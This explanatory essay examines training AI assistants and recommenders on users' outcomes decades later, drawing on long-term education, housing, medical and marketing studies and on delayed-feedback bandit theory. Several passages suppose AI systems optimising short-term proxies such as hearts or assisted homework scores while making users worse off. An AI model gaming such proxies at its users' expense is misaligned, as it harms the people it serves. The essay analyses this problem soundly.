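# Learning from feedback that arrives decades late: training systems on their users' life-long outcomes

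## What would it mean to train a system on its users' later lives?

Training a system on its users' later lives means changing how it behaves according to what happens to them years or decades after they use it, such as what they earn, whether they fall ill and what they buy. The system might be an AI assistant, a tutoring program or a recommender (software that picks the products, videos or posts a person sees). Any of these could plausibly influence a user's career or habits. But a career takes decades to unfold, and today's training methods mostly use numbers that arrive within seconds or days. Economists, doctors and marketing researchers have faced a similar problem for much longer, because the effects of a preschool programme or a drug can outlast the study that tests it.

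Suppose schools give 12-year-olds a study assistant for a year, and its builders want to judge it by what those children earn at 40. Earnings are a crude measure of a life, but tax offices record them. Children who start at 12 in 2026 will turn 40 in 2054, so the builders would wait 28 years for the result.

### The training loop

Training on that outcome would go round in four steps.

1. The assistant acts. A girl is stuck on fractions, and it offers her a hint, or the full answer, or an easier problem to try first.
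2. The action affects her, probably very slightly. She may understand fractions a little better, or she may get used to asking.
3. Someone records an outcome, in this case her earnings at 40.
4. The builders change the assistant so that whatever led to good outcomes becomes more likely with the next children.

The assistant's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose between the hint and the answer, and training changes this rule. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase, in this case the girl's earnings or something computed from them. Her year with the assistant is an *exposure*, meaning contact with something whose effect is being studied. An exposure is usually called a *treatment* if an experimenter assigns it. Her earnings at 40 are the *long-run outcome*, the result that matters in the end. The children who start in the same year form a *cohort*, a group who share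 a period of birth or first exposure.

The same loop applies to other products. The builders of a health assistant that talks to 45-year-olds about diet and exercise might wait to see which of them have had a heart attack by 70. A seller whose shopping recommender shows students one brand of coffee might look at which brand they buy at 40. The seller and the buyer may well disagree about which outcome is good, and data on later purchases would not settle that.

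### Why the target is a difference

Most of the difficulty sits in the words "whatever led to" in the fourth step. Suppose the children who used the assistant earn $64,000 a year at 40, and the children who did not use it earn $58,000. (All these figures are invented.) It would be a mistake to credit the assistant with $6,000. Perhaps the schools that bought it were richer, or the parents who insisted on it were the kind who also pay for university. If the same users would have earned $63,000 without it, the assistant added $1,000 and the other $5,000 was there from the start:

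difference between users and non-users = effect on the users + the users' head start

The useful quantity is the *treatment effect*, the average difference between people's outcomes with the exposure and the outcomes the same people would have had without it. If Y(1) is a person's earnings at 40 with the assistant and Y(0) is that person's earnings without it, the treatment effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both numbers for one person, because each person either had the assistant at 12 or didn't.

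This also matters during training, even if every child in the country has the assistant. Suppose the policy happens to give harder problems to quick pupils, who tend to earn more later with or without them. A training procedure that simply reinforces whatever came before high earnings will then teach the system to give hard problems to everyone, including children who find them too difficult.

(There is a sense in which the distinction disappears. For a fixed group of children, what they would have earned without the assistant is a constant, so the policy with the highest average earnings is also the policy with the largest treatment effect. The trouble comes from the data. Builders have to compare policies using different children, and if the children differ, so will their earnings.)

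Random assignment is the cleanest way to remove the head start. A random draw decides which children get the assistant, or which get version A and which get version B. Because the draw doesn't depend on parents or talent, the two groups would on average have earned the same without the treatment. Any remaining head start is due to chance and tends to shrink as the groups grow. The difference in average earnings therefore estimates the treatment effect, and researchers don't have to list all the ways richer families differ from poorer ones.

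The conclusions an experiment can support depend on exactly what it randomises. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a recent experiment in which Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different modes of interaction and types of conversation with a chatbot, then followed their use for four weeks. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to the outcomes measured. People who used the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but participants chose how much to use it. Heavy use may have made people feel worse, or people who already felt worse may have turned to the chatbot more. Separating those explanations would require randomising the amount of use itself, or at least something that raises or lowers it.

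### Where rewards come from now

The fourth step usually uses reinforcement learning, which Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, describe as learning to reach a goal by trial and error. Traditionally, the environment supplies the reward, such as points in a video game, and the system learns to maximise the total, with later rewards usually counting for less. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, used human judgments instead. A person chooses the better of two short stretches of behaviour, and a model learns from many such choices to predict the person's preferences. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, reports that the stretches lasted one to two seconds. A conversation has no built-in score, so language models are trained in a similar way. Raters compare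 candidate answers to the same question, and a second model, the preference model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Its prediction serves as the reward while the first model trains.

That account is no longer quite complete. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written specifications of how a model should behave, though human feedback is still central. Rewards can also come from checks instead of opinions, for instance from the result of running a program that a coding system wrote. Such a check may be far more reliable than a rater's opinion, but it too usually gives a result quickly, and it doesn't show what later happened to the user.

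Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that the methods now used to steer AI assistants rely heavily on conversational ratings, pairwise comparisons and other measures of immediate satisfaction. They add that training on written principles reduces that reliance but still tends to judge one output at a time.

### Seconds, months, decades

For the study assistant, feedback could arrive on three timescales.

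| Feedback | When it arrives | What it could be for the study assistant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rating | Seconds | A pupil or paid rater prefers one explanation of fractions to another | Whether the pupil can do fractions next week |
| A platform experiment | Days to months | Pupils get one of two versions at random, and sit a test at the end of term | Whether the gain lasts into adult life |
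| A life outcome | Decades | Earnings at 40 | Which of the year's thousands of hints mattered |

Ratings are cheap, and much of their appeal is that developers can collect so many. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an older forum essay, gives a rough estimate for a system that learns to change people's minds. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys about 30 million ten-minute chats, each ending with a question about what the person now believes. The essay acknowledges that the answer is a poor reward, because it is short-term and because people do not always believe what they say they believe. Follow-up surveys are possible, but data on whether a change of mind lasts are harder to get. A bigger budget could pay for more surveys, but developers would still have to wait years for the results.

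*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on its own users' reactions, a working example of the middle timescale that includes all four steps of the loop. The chatbot replies, and the user can press and hold on the reply to leave a heart, which happens to about one reply in a thousand. The researchers collected a million replies, with and without hearts, and trained a model to predict the probability of a heart. They then updated the policy using that prediction as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. One round of this took one to two days on 256 processors. To test the results, they randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The version with a light weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and the version with a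 heavy weight received 28% more.

Because the assignment was random, those percentages are treatment effects. The evidence for choosing hearts is weaker. Hearts are a *proxy*, a short-term measure that stands in for the long-run outcome, and Han and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction. They picked hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active between days 8 and 14. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of returning. This is a correlation, not a result of random assignment. Cheerful or enthusiastic people may do both, and the statistical controls, which included how many prompts a person wrote on the first day, can only partly rule this out. The experiment therefore shows that the new policy earned more hearts, but not that earning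 more hearts makes users come back or that coming back is good for them.

Han and colleagues also caution that "very long-term" signals can be much harder to model. Their example is user retention, which they measured over two weeks. A user's earnings at 40 would be known only about 27 years after they used the study assistant.

The best argument for training on later outcomes comes from Silver and Sutton. Raters who judge an answer before seeing its consequences can reward only what already looks good to them, so a system trained this way will not find teaching methods that raters underrate. Silver and Sutton would rather take rewards from consequences in the world, such as exam results, health measures and income. A pupil may dislike struggling with a problem, and a rater may mark the struggle down, even if it improves the pupil's exam results. This argument seems right as far as it goes,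 but the personal assistants they sketch, a language tutor and a health coach, learn over months or perhaps years. They concede that any system that learns from the physical world has to wait for the consequences, though they see a possible benefit in the delay, as a natural brake on AI self-improvement. Using income as a reward for a system that teaches a 12-year-old would mean waiting until she is old enough to earn one.

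### Delay and noise

The slow number is hard to learn from for two reasons, which people often confuse. The first is delay. The 2026 assistant's builders get their first earnings figure in 2054. By then they will have replaced the assistant many times, and schools may teach different things for different jobs, so even a perfectly clear answer about the old version would come too late to improve it.

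The other difficulty is noise, meaning all the variation in earnings that has nothing to do with the assistant. Parents, health, a lucky first job, the town where a person lives and the state of the economy in 2054 all affect earnings at 40, and a year of help with fractions has a small effect by comparison. Denton and colleagues make the same point about psychological effects, which are hard to trace to a model's behaviour because users meet AI alongside so many other influences. Even with the 2054 tax records in hand, a few hundred children would probably be too few to detect the effect. Random assignment removes the systematic head start but not this noise. The two difficulties tend to grow together, since a longer wait gives other influences more time to act. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing for assistants that serve long-term well-being, describe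 feedback as becoming "sparse and noisy" as the horizon lengthens, and say that training replaces it with denser proxies.

The first of two remedies is to use a proxy. Instead of earnings at 40, the builders measure an exam score at 13. This cuts the wait from 28 years to one, and often reduces the noise too, because less has happened to the child in between. But a proxy may improve while the long-term outcome gets worse, so much depends on which one the builders choose. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people did arithmetic and reading tasks with or without AI help. The help improved performance while it was available, but once it was removed, the people who had received it did worse and gave up more often than those who never had it. A study assistant rewarded for scores on homework done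 with its help could therefore score well while making students worse at working alone. A test taken without the assistant would reveal the problem, and the results need not take any longer to arrive, though experiments of this kind can't show whether the harm lasts for years.

The second remedy uses the real outcome, but from people whose careers are still under way. If an earlier version of the assistant had reached schools in 2012, its first users would be 26 now. Older people's records show how earnings at 26 relate to earnings at 40, so a statistician could use these users' earnings so far to estimate what they will earn later. These users would be a *partial cohort*, a group that researchers have followed for only part of the time over which the outcome appears. The wait is longer than for an exam score, and the estimate assumes that careers will develop roughly as they did for the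 older people. The method also does little by itself to reduce noise, since a 26-year-old's pay depends on much besides a year of help with fractions.

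## What do studies that waited decades show?

Both remedies depend on a link between early measurements and later lives. A few research teams could study that link directly because someone ran an experiment or made a mistake long ago, and the people involved have since grown up. Their studies cover classrooms, housing, a drug and groceries, but not software. A year of preschool is also a much bigger intervention than a year of hints about fractions, so the sizes of the effects don't carry over to the study assistant, though the patterns might.

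| Exposure | How researchers made the comparison | People | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classrooms from age 5, Tennessee (Project STAR) | Random assignment | 11,571 pupils | About 20 years |
| Preschool at 4, Boston | Admissions lottery | 4,215 applicants | About 20 years |
| Pre-kindergarten at 4, Tennessee | Random offers and a waiting list | 2,990 children | About 7 years |
| A voucher to leave public housing, five US cities | Random assignment | 4,604 families | 14 to 18 years |
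| The drug DES before birth | Patients against matched women | 8 patients, 32 others | 15 to 22 years |
| Having lived in another US region | Migrants against lifelong residents | About 38,000 households | Up to 50 years |

The Tennessee pre-kindergarten study hasn't waited anything like decades. It belongs here because its early and later results point in opposite directions.

### Gains that fade and return

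In 1985 Tennessee began Project STAR, in which 79 schools randomly assigned young children and their teachers to small classes of about 15 or ordinary classes of about 22. The children stayed in the same type of class until the end of third grade, when they were about nine. After one year, the children in small classes scored about 5 percentile points higher on tests than those in ordinary classes.

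Chetty, Friedman and colleagues (2011), in *How Does Your Kindergarten Classroom Affect Your Earnings?*, found almost all of these pupils in US tax records some twenty years later. Small classes had raised the share in college at age 20 by 1.8 percentage points, from about 26%. They had no detectable effect on earnings at 27, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gain or loss of several hundred dollars a year. (Statisticians have since used the class-size data to test a method for forecasting long-run effects.)

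The experiment's better-known result comes from a different comparison. The experiment also assigned children to particular classrooms at random, so Chetty, Friedman and colleagues could compare good classrooms with poor ones in the same school. They judged a classroom by how well a child's classmates scored at the end of the year. Children in better classrooms scored higher that year, but most of this advantage disappeared in later grades. By their mid-twenties, however, they earned more. An improvement of one standard deviation in classroom quality, roughly the step from an average classroom to one better than five in six, raised earnings by about 3%.

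Researchers call the first half of this pattern *fade-out* and sometimes call the second half *re-emergence*. After the test advantage had mostly gone, teachers in fourth and eighth grade still rated these children higher for effort and behaviour. The re-emergence may have happened because the children had picked up habits that school tests don't measure but employers pay for. But a "better classroom" here is a mixture of the teacher, the other children and luck, so schools can't arrange one at will.

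Boston had more applicants for preschool than places, and its assignment system broke ties at random. Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters (2021), in *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston*, compared four-year-olds who won and lost those ties between 1997 and 2003, then looked them up in national college records in 2020. Attending preschool raised the share who started college on time by 8 percentage points, from 46%. High school graduation rose by 6 points, and the share who took the SAT, a college entrance exam, rose by 9. But the estimated effects on Massachusetts state tests, which pupils take at several points between third and tenth grade, were small and indistinguishable from zero.

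Anyone who judged the programme only by those tests would have concluded that it failed. But during their school years, the children who had attended preschool were suspended less often, and fewer of them spent time in juvenile detention. Gray-Lobe and colleagues see this as support for the idea that early education works partly through behaviour. That's a reasonable interpretation, but the lottery can't confirm it. The lottery shows that preschool changed both behaviour and college attendance, but not whether one change led to the other.

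Some of the college effect may also be a difference in timing. The gain in college attendance shrinks from 8 points to 5.4 when late starters are counted, which suggests that some of the children who lost the lottery went to college a little later. The effect on finishing college looks positive but is imprecise, partly because the youngest applicants were not yet old enough to have graduated in 2020. Their records stop before the outcome could have appeared, which statisticians call *censoring*. The test gain during the preschool year, which is the early half of the fade-out, comes from studies of later cohorts in the same programme. The full Boston curve, which rises, flattens and rises again, therefore combines results from children who attended in different years.

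A faded gain doesn't always return, and one that does may not last. Head Start is the US government's preschool programme for poor families. In 2009 the economist David Deming compared siblings who did and did not attend, and found that the attenders' test gains had faded but they were doing better as adults. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) reports that when other researchers followed Deming's siblings for longer, the adult gains shrank, and that the effects were mostly negative among children who had attended more recently. Sibling comparisons are weaker evidence than lotteries, since parents may have reasons for sending one child and keeping another at home. Still, these results are a reason not to treat any single measurement as final, even one taken in adulthood.

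Suppose the study assistant's users do better than other pupils in an exam at 13 but not in one at 16. The builders couldn't tell from these results alone whether the benefit had gone for good or continued in something the exams don't measure. They would need to have recorded other things, such as attendance or whether pupils finish work without help, and to have some evidence that those things matter for earnings.

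### An early gain that became a loss

A faded gain at least leaves the early measurement pointing in a harmless direction. In Tennessee's pre-kindergarten programme the direction changed.

The programme served four-year-olds from low-income families, paid licensed teachers at public-school rates, and initially met nine of the ten standards that a national research institute then recommended. At 79 sites with too many applicants, children were randomly assigned to receive an offer or go on the waiting list. Durkin and colleagues have followed both groups since.

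At the end of the pre-kindergarten year, the researchers tested a subsample of children whose parents had agreed. Those who had attended were ahead, especially if they had started behind or spoke a first language other than English. A year later, most of the gains were no longer statistically significant. In third grade, the children who had attended scored lower than the others on state tests, with clear differences in maths and science. The gap was widest in sixth grade, when they were about 12. By then they also had more disciplinary infractions, poorer attendance and more special education placements, but were no more likely to repeat a year.

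Nobody has established why. The children who attended did not go on to noticeably worse schools or weaker teachers. The care that the other children received may be part of the explanation. In the subsample, 63% of those who missed pre-kindergarten spent the year at home with a parent, relative or other carer, and most of the rest went to Head Start or private childcare. The study therefore compared this programme with mostly home-based care, and the effect could be different where the alternative was worse. The 12% of children who went on to good schools and had good teachers there did gain from pre-kindergarten on their third-grade tests, which might mean that good schooling can preserve an early gain. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the lottery didn't determine which children would later attend good schools.

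It is not yet known whether the Tennessee children will be worse off as adults. Tennessee's tests could be misleading, since Boston's missed a gain, but that possibility should not be relied on because behaviour improved in Boston and deteriorated in Tennessee. If preschool benefits adults through its effect on behaviour, the Tennessee children may have no hidden benefit. They are now between about 20 and 22, old enough for researchers to begin finding out from college records.

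This pattern is the most worrying of the three for anyone training a system. A reward based on scores at the end of the pre-kindergarten year would have favoured more of what Tennessee was doing, and each round of training would have moved the system further in the wrong direction. The same would have happened with a reward for calming irregular heartbeats, because certain heart drugs did that but increased deaths.

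### One age group gains and another doesn't

The third pattern is easy to miss even when a study measures the right outcome. Between 1994 and 1998 the US housing department ran an experiment called Moving to Opportunity for families with children who lived in public housing in very poor neighbourhoods. It randomly assigned the families to three groups. One group received a rent voucher that they could at first use only in areas with a poverty rate below 10%, another received an ordinary voucher, and a control group received no voucher.

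Evaluators who looked 10 to 15 years later found that the adults who had moved were healthier and happier, but found no effect on earnings for parents or children. Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016), in *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, used tax records up to 2012 and split the children by age at the draw. Among those under 13, the offer of a restricted voucher raised earnings in the mid-twenties by $1,624 a year, compared with an average of $11,270 in the control group. Only 48% of these families used the voucher, so the estimated effect of moving was about twice as large, at $3,477 a year, or 31%. Among children aged 13 to 18, the offer lowered earnings by $967, though chance could account for that figure. The parents' earnings didn't change.

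To explain why the earlier evaluators had found no effect, Chetty and colleagues reran their own analysis under the limits those evaluators had faced. The standard error in the last column measures how much an estimate would typically vary by chance, and an estimate smaller than about twice its standard error is hard to tell from zero.

| Children included and earnings used | Effect of the restricted voucher offer on yearly earnings | Standard error |
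|---|---|---|
| Under 13 at the draw, earnings at 24 or older, 2008–2012 | +$1,624 | $662 |
| All children together, same ages and years | +$303 | $578 |
| Under 13 at the draw, earnings at 24 or older, 2008 only | +$1,841 | $1,340 |
| Under 13 at the draw, earnings at 16 to 21 | −$31 | $230 |

Pooling all the children hides the effect because the older ones pull the average down. Stopping in 2008 gives an estimate of about the right size but indistinguishable from chance, because only 552 earnings records by then came from young movers who had reached 24. In the last row, earnings at 20 show no effect, even though they seem an excellent stand-in for earnings at 40, being the same quantity from the same tax forms. The gains appeared only once the children had finished their education and started proper jobs.

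The effect found by splitting the sample by age could be luck, because earlier researchers had already split it by sex, race and city, and anyone who tries enough subgroups will find an effect in one of them by chance. Chetty and colleagues reply that they expected the split by age to matter, because a separate study of more than five million families who moved had suggested that each extra childhood year in a better area helps. The result also survived a statistical test that allows for all the subgroups tried so far. This is a strong reply, but it doesn't settle what the age pattern means. Children who moved younger also spent more years in the new neighbourhood, and the experiment can't separate the effect of their age from that of their longer exposure.

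Some of the paper's most quotable numbers are also still forecasts. It estimates that moving at age eight raises a child's lifetime earnings by about $302,000, but the participants were then in their twenties, so the figure depends mostly on years they had not yet lived. Researchers are still waiting for other outcomes, and the National Institute on Aging lists a project that links the participants to death records through 2024.

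More recent evidence is consistent with this. From the 1990s to 2010, a federal programme called HOPE VI spent about $17 billion on replacing run-down housing projects with mixed-income neighbourhoods. *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods* (Chetty, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) found that average incomes in the rebuilt areas rose, but adults in the public housing units gained nothing. Presumably better-off people had moved in, so the neighbourhood average would have been a poor measure of how the residents themselves fared. Children who grew up there did gain, with adult earnings about 16% higher according to Business Report's *Study*, a short news summary. Spotlight on Poverty explains that the researchers compared the rebuilt sites with similarly distressed areas that the programme had passed over. Because the sites were not chosen by lottery, this comparison leaves more room for hidden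 differences than Moving to Opportunity did.

If a study assistant helped 10-year-olds and distracted 14-year-olds, its average effect could be close to zero, and the builders might conclude it did nothing. Analyzing each age group separately would reveal the difference if the builders had enough users of each age and chose the groups before looking at the results.

### Why doctors noticed DES

Doctors discovered one of medicine's best-known delayed harms without a long follow-up study. From the 1940s, American doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage. A randomised trial in Chicago had found by 1953 that it didn't work, but many doctors kept prescribing it. In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston began to see young women with adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer that is very rare at that age.

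In *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971) matched each of eight patients with this cancer to four women born at the same hospital at about the same time, then looked for differences between their mothers' pregnancies. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, compared with none of the other 32 mothers.

Eight patients were enough because the cancer was so rare. Later estimates put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 for daughters exposed before birth, or around ten cases among 10,000 daughters, where doctors would otherwise expect fewer than one. If DES had instead caused ten extra cases of a disease that 12% of women get anyway, those 10,000 daughters would have had 1,210 cases instead of 1,200, and chance alone commonly shifts a total of that size by about 30 in either direction. DES would have made just as many women sick, but doctors would have had no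 reason to ask about prescriptions from twenty years before.

DES also seems to have raised the risk of a common disease, breast cancer, but this took far longer to find. In *Adverse Health Outcomes in Women Exposed in Utero to Diethylstilbestrol*, Hoover and colleagues (2011) used a follow-up of more than 6,000 women. After the age of 40, the exposed daughters developed breast cancer at about 1.8 times the rate of the unexposed. The uncertainty range ran from almost no increase to a tripling, so the effect was only just distinguishable from chance, even forty years after the first eight patients and with a large group assembled for the purpose.

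Any effect of a study assistant on earnings would be hard to notice, like an increase in a common disease. Modest pay at 40 is common, so if a woman earns a little less than she otherwise would have, nobody will think to ask which software she used when she was 12.

### What people go on buying

Consumer researchers can compare people who move house with their new neighbours, though they have no equivalent of the Boston lottery. Many American grocery brands sell much better in some regions than in others. *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow, 2012) combined a survey of where households had lived with records of what they bought. The shops, prices and advertisements around a family change as soon as it moves. If the family still buys more of the brand that dominated its old region than its new neighbours do, the likely cause is something it brought with it.

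About 60% of the difference between migrants' purchases and those of their new region disappeared right after the move, and the rest faded slowly. In an invented example, if a brand had 60% of the market in the old region and 40% in the new one, new migrants would give it about 48% of their purchases, and more than twenty years later they would still give it about 44%. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow detected a difference even among people who had moved fifty years earlier.

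However, they compared people who had moved at different times instead of following the same people for fifty years, and those who moved in the 1950s may have differed from recent migrants in other ways. The migrants had also spent years shopping, eating and watching television in one place, so it would be a stretch to conclude that a recommender could give a student a lasting preference for a brand of coffee by showing it to her for a year. Still, past exposure clearly can influence purchases for a long time, and a seller who measured only the first month after a promotion might miss a good part of its effect.

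Connell, Brucks and Nielsen (2014) came closer to studying the effect of a single message in *How Childhood Advertising Exposure Can Create Biased Product Evaluations That Persist into Adulthood*. In a series of experiments, they asked adults about sweet breakfast cereals and the cartoon characters that had advertised them. Adults who first saw a character before they were 13 tended to feel more warmly about it, and to judge the cereal healthier, than adults who first saw it later. The bias could extend to new products that used the same character. But the researchers did not control which advertisements anyone saw as a child. People who were young during a campaign belong to a different generation from people who were already adults, and may view cereal differently for that reason. The study also measured opinions about healthiness, not what people ate over their lives.

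(Thirteen turns up in both this study and Moving to Opportunity. It would be unwise to make anything of that. In each case the researchers chose the cut-off, and the housing data show a gradual decline with age, with no clear threshold.)

### The results that stay in the drawer

These studies are famous, and striking results help make a study famous. Journals and newspapers like to report a gain that vanishes for ten years and then returns as higher pay. Most people would have guessed that a vanished gain stays vanished, so researchers who find that result may never write it up, and others may never get the money to look.

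Long follow-ups also let researchers make more comparisons, some of which will look impressive by chance. A team with twenty years of records can examine earnings, college, marriage, health and arrests, each at several ages and for several groups. If the team reports mainly the chance results, readers will mistake noise for the re-emergence of an effect.

When only statistically significant results are published, the published estimates of a real effect tend to be too large, even if the studies are honest. In Moving to Opportunity, the estimated effect on young children's later earnings had a standard error of $662, so an estimate had to be about $1,300 or more to be significant. Suppose the true effect of a similar programme is $500. Most studies of that size would find nothing significant, and those that found a significant gain would report at least $1,300, more than two and a half times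 the true effect. The problem is worst for small studies. Much of the early enthusiasm for preschool came from the Perry and Abecedarian projects, which randomly assigned small numbers of very disadvantaged children to intensive programmes in the 1960s and 1970s and reported large benefits in adulthood. Durkin and colleagues point out that a statewide programme is less intensive and serves more varied families, so there were good reasons to expect smaller effects from it even if the early estimates were accurate.

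Researchers do publish some unwelcome long-term results. The evaluators of Moving to Opportunity reported finding no effect on earnings, and the Tennessee researchers published results that few supporters of preschool can have wanted. Lotteries and government records help because they give researchers less freedom to choose whom to count and what to measure. But nobody has a complete list of the long follow-ups that people have started, including those with dull results, so we can't work out how often an early gain fades for good, fades and then returns, or turns into a loss.

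## How much does a delay of decades slow learning?

A long follow-up study produces one result about one programme. That may be enough for a school board deciding whether to fund preschool, but training requires a series of results, so the pace of learning depends on how often the builders can repeat the training loop.

The builders of the 2026 study assistant see its users' earnings in 2054 and make their first correction. The 12-year-olds who use the corrected version turn 40 in 2082, when the builders can make a second correction. The third comes in 2110 and the fourth in 2138, so they can make only three in the first century. By contrast, the Meta researchers who trained a chatbot on users' heart reactions needed a day or two of computing per round, so once they had the reactions, they could have made three corrections in a week.

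Releasing a new version every year wouldn't avoid this delay. From 2054, the builders would get a new result each year and could make a correction each year. But the 2055 results would be for the 2027 version, which they designed before seeing any earnings data. The first version shaped by earnings data would appear in 2054, and nobody could learn how its users fared until 2082.

Having more users doesn't shorten the wait either. With a million children instead of a thousand, the builders can compare two versions more precisely, or test a hundred versions at once, which is valuable if the best version is already among the hundred. But suppose the results in 2054 show that hints helped confident pupils and discouraged the others, and this gives someone an idea for a new kind of hint. Measuring the new hint's long-term effects will take another 28 years, however many children used the old versions.

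### How far a few corrections can go

Theorists measure the loss from slow learning as *regret*, the total reward the learner would have got by making the best single choice from the start, minus the total it actually got. Suppose version B of the assistant raises a child's yearly income at age 40 by $100 more than version A does. Each child who gets A then adds $100 to the regret, so if builders give A to 10,000 children before they settle on B, the regret is $1 million.

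Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, worked out how regret depends on the number of rounds. A *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, is one in which a learner chooses repeatedly among fixed options and sees only the result of the option it chose. In the batched version the learner serves T users in M groups, and can change its mind only between groups. Their method gives every remaining option to equal numbers of users, drops the options that are clearly behind at the end of each group, and gives the last group whichever option is leading. With K options, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to

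√K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no other method can do much better. If the assistant has a million new users a year, T is 100 million over a century.

| Corrections | Groups (M) | Power of T | Size of that power for 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100,000,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 | about 215,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 4/7 | about 37,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 8/15 | about 18,000 |
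| After every user | 100 million | 1/2 | 10,000 |

The last column leaves out constants, so it can only be used to compare rows. The first correction gives most of the improvement, and three corrections get within a factor of about two of what a learner could do with no delay. Medicine has long had to work with similarly few rounds, and *Batched bandit problems* (2015) analyses the case of two, three or four rounds, motivated by clinical trials.

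This result shouldn't reassure the study assistant's builders much, though. The theorem covers picking the best item from a fixed list in an unchanging world, whereas the builders would want corrections largely to improve the list itself. The theorem also lets the learner choose the size of each group, and a good schedule starts with a very small one. With four groups and 100 million users, the first group should contain about 18,000 children, and the first two together about 2.5 million. But a product with a million new users a year will have served 28 million before its builders make their first correction.

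### Twenty-eight million children before the first result

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, analysed this situation in general. Their motivating example was web advertising, where a site has to choose advertisements for new visitors before it knows whether earlier visitors clicked. They found that the extra regret depends on the largest number of outcomes the learner is still waiting for at any one time, which is 28 million for the assistant.

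How much harm the 28 million do depends on whether the world stays the same. In what theorists call the *stochastic* case, each option's results always come from the same distribution, so a hint that helps the children of 2026 would help the children of 2054 just as much. The delay then adds to the regret:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + (shortfall of each worse option × outcomes outstanding for it)

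If the builders split the first 28 million children evenly between A and B, 14 million of them get the worse version. At $100 each, the delay costs $1.4 billion in yearly earnings. This is roughly a one-off loss, so it doesn't grow if the assistant runs for another century, and the average loss per child shrinks towards zero as more children use it.

In the *adversarial* case, the theory makes no assumption about how outcomes behave over time, so a guarantee has to hold even if an opponent picked them to mislead the learner. Here the delay multiplies the regret. Joulani and colleagues' method runs many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm in rotation, and each copy waits for the result of its last choice before it makes another. With G outcomes outstanding, this takes G + 1 copies, and each copy gets only a small share of the n users. If f(n) is the guarantee without delay, the guarantee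 with delay is

(G + 1) × f(n / (G + 1))

For many problems f(n) grows with the square root of n, and the formula then gives √(G + 1) times the original guarantee. With 28 million outstanding outcomes, that factor is about 5,300. If the builders score each child's outcome between 0 and 1, regret over 100 million children can't exceed 100 million anyway. The formula limits it to about 53 million times a constant, which guarantees almost nothing. Each of the 28 million copies would act only three or four times in the century, which matches the earlier count of corrections.

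The intuition comes from an older result that Joulani and colleagues build on. If the best option changes once every 28 years, then by the time the builders find out which version was best, a different one is, and they have to start again. Pooling the data from all 28 million children doesn't help, because all of it is about a period that has ended.

These are upper limits on the regret of particular methods, and the actual regret may be lower. When they published, Joulani and colleagues could show that the limits were tight only for a learner that sees how every option would have turned out. The assistant's builders never see that, since each child uses one version. The labour market also isn't adversarial. The assistant probably falls between the two cases, because children's minds change slowly while schools and jobs may change a great deal.

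(Regret is also a forgiving standard when the world changes. It compares the builders with the best single version used for the whole century, and if every version goes out of date, matching the best of them isn't much of an achievement.)

Limiting the number of children who use an unproven assistant would reduce the regret added by the delay. With 10,000 new users a year instead of a million, only 280,000 outcomes would be outstanding, and in the stochastic case the added regret would fall a hundredfold. But if the assistant turns out to be good, the children who went without it will have missed its benefits, and that loss also counts as regret once "no assistant" is one of the options.

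### An answer about a system that nobody uses

Both formulas assume that the options still exist when the results come in, which is doubtful for software. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) announced the company's most capable model of the time on 23 April 2026. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT 174 days later, on 14 October, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's notices. A period of 28 years is nearly 59 times as long. The model's successor in ChatGPT, GPT-5.6 Sol, arrived on 9 July with a retirement date of 23 December. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it will generally keep retiring models that are two generations old, to free computing power for newer ones.

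Models last longer for companies that build their own products on them. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had no shutdown date for such customers by the start of December. GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, is due to shut down after about 16 months. Fine-tuned copies, which customers have trained further for their own purposes, stop working on the same day. A study assistant built on a fine-tuned GPT-5 would have lasted little more than one school year.

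A company that owned its model could keep the old version running, or at least keep a copy, but the world would still have changed. A result in 2054 would show how the assistant of 2026 affected people who left school in the 2030s and built careers in the 2040s. The builders would use that result to choose a version for children who will turn 40 in 2082. They would have to assume that the same kind of help has the same effect on people born 28 years later, and they couldn't test that assumption with the earnings data.

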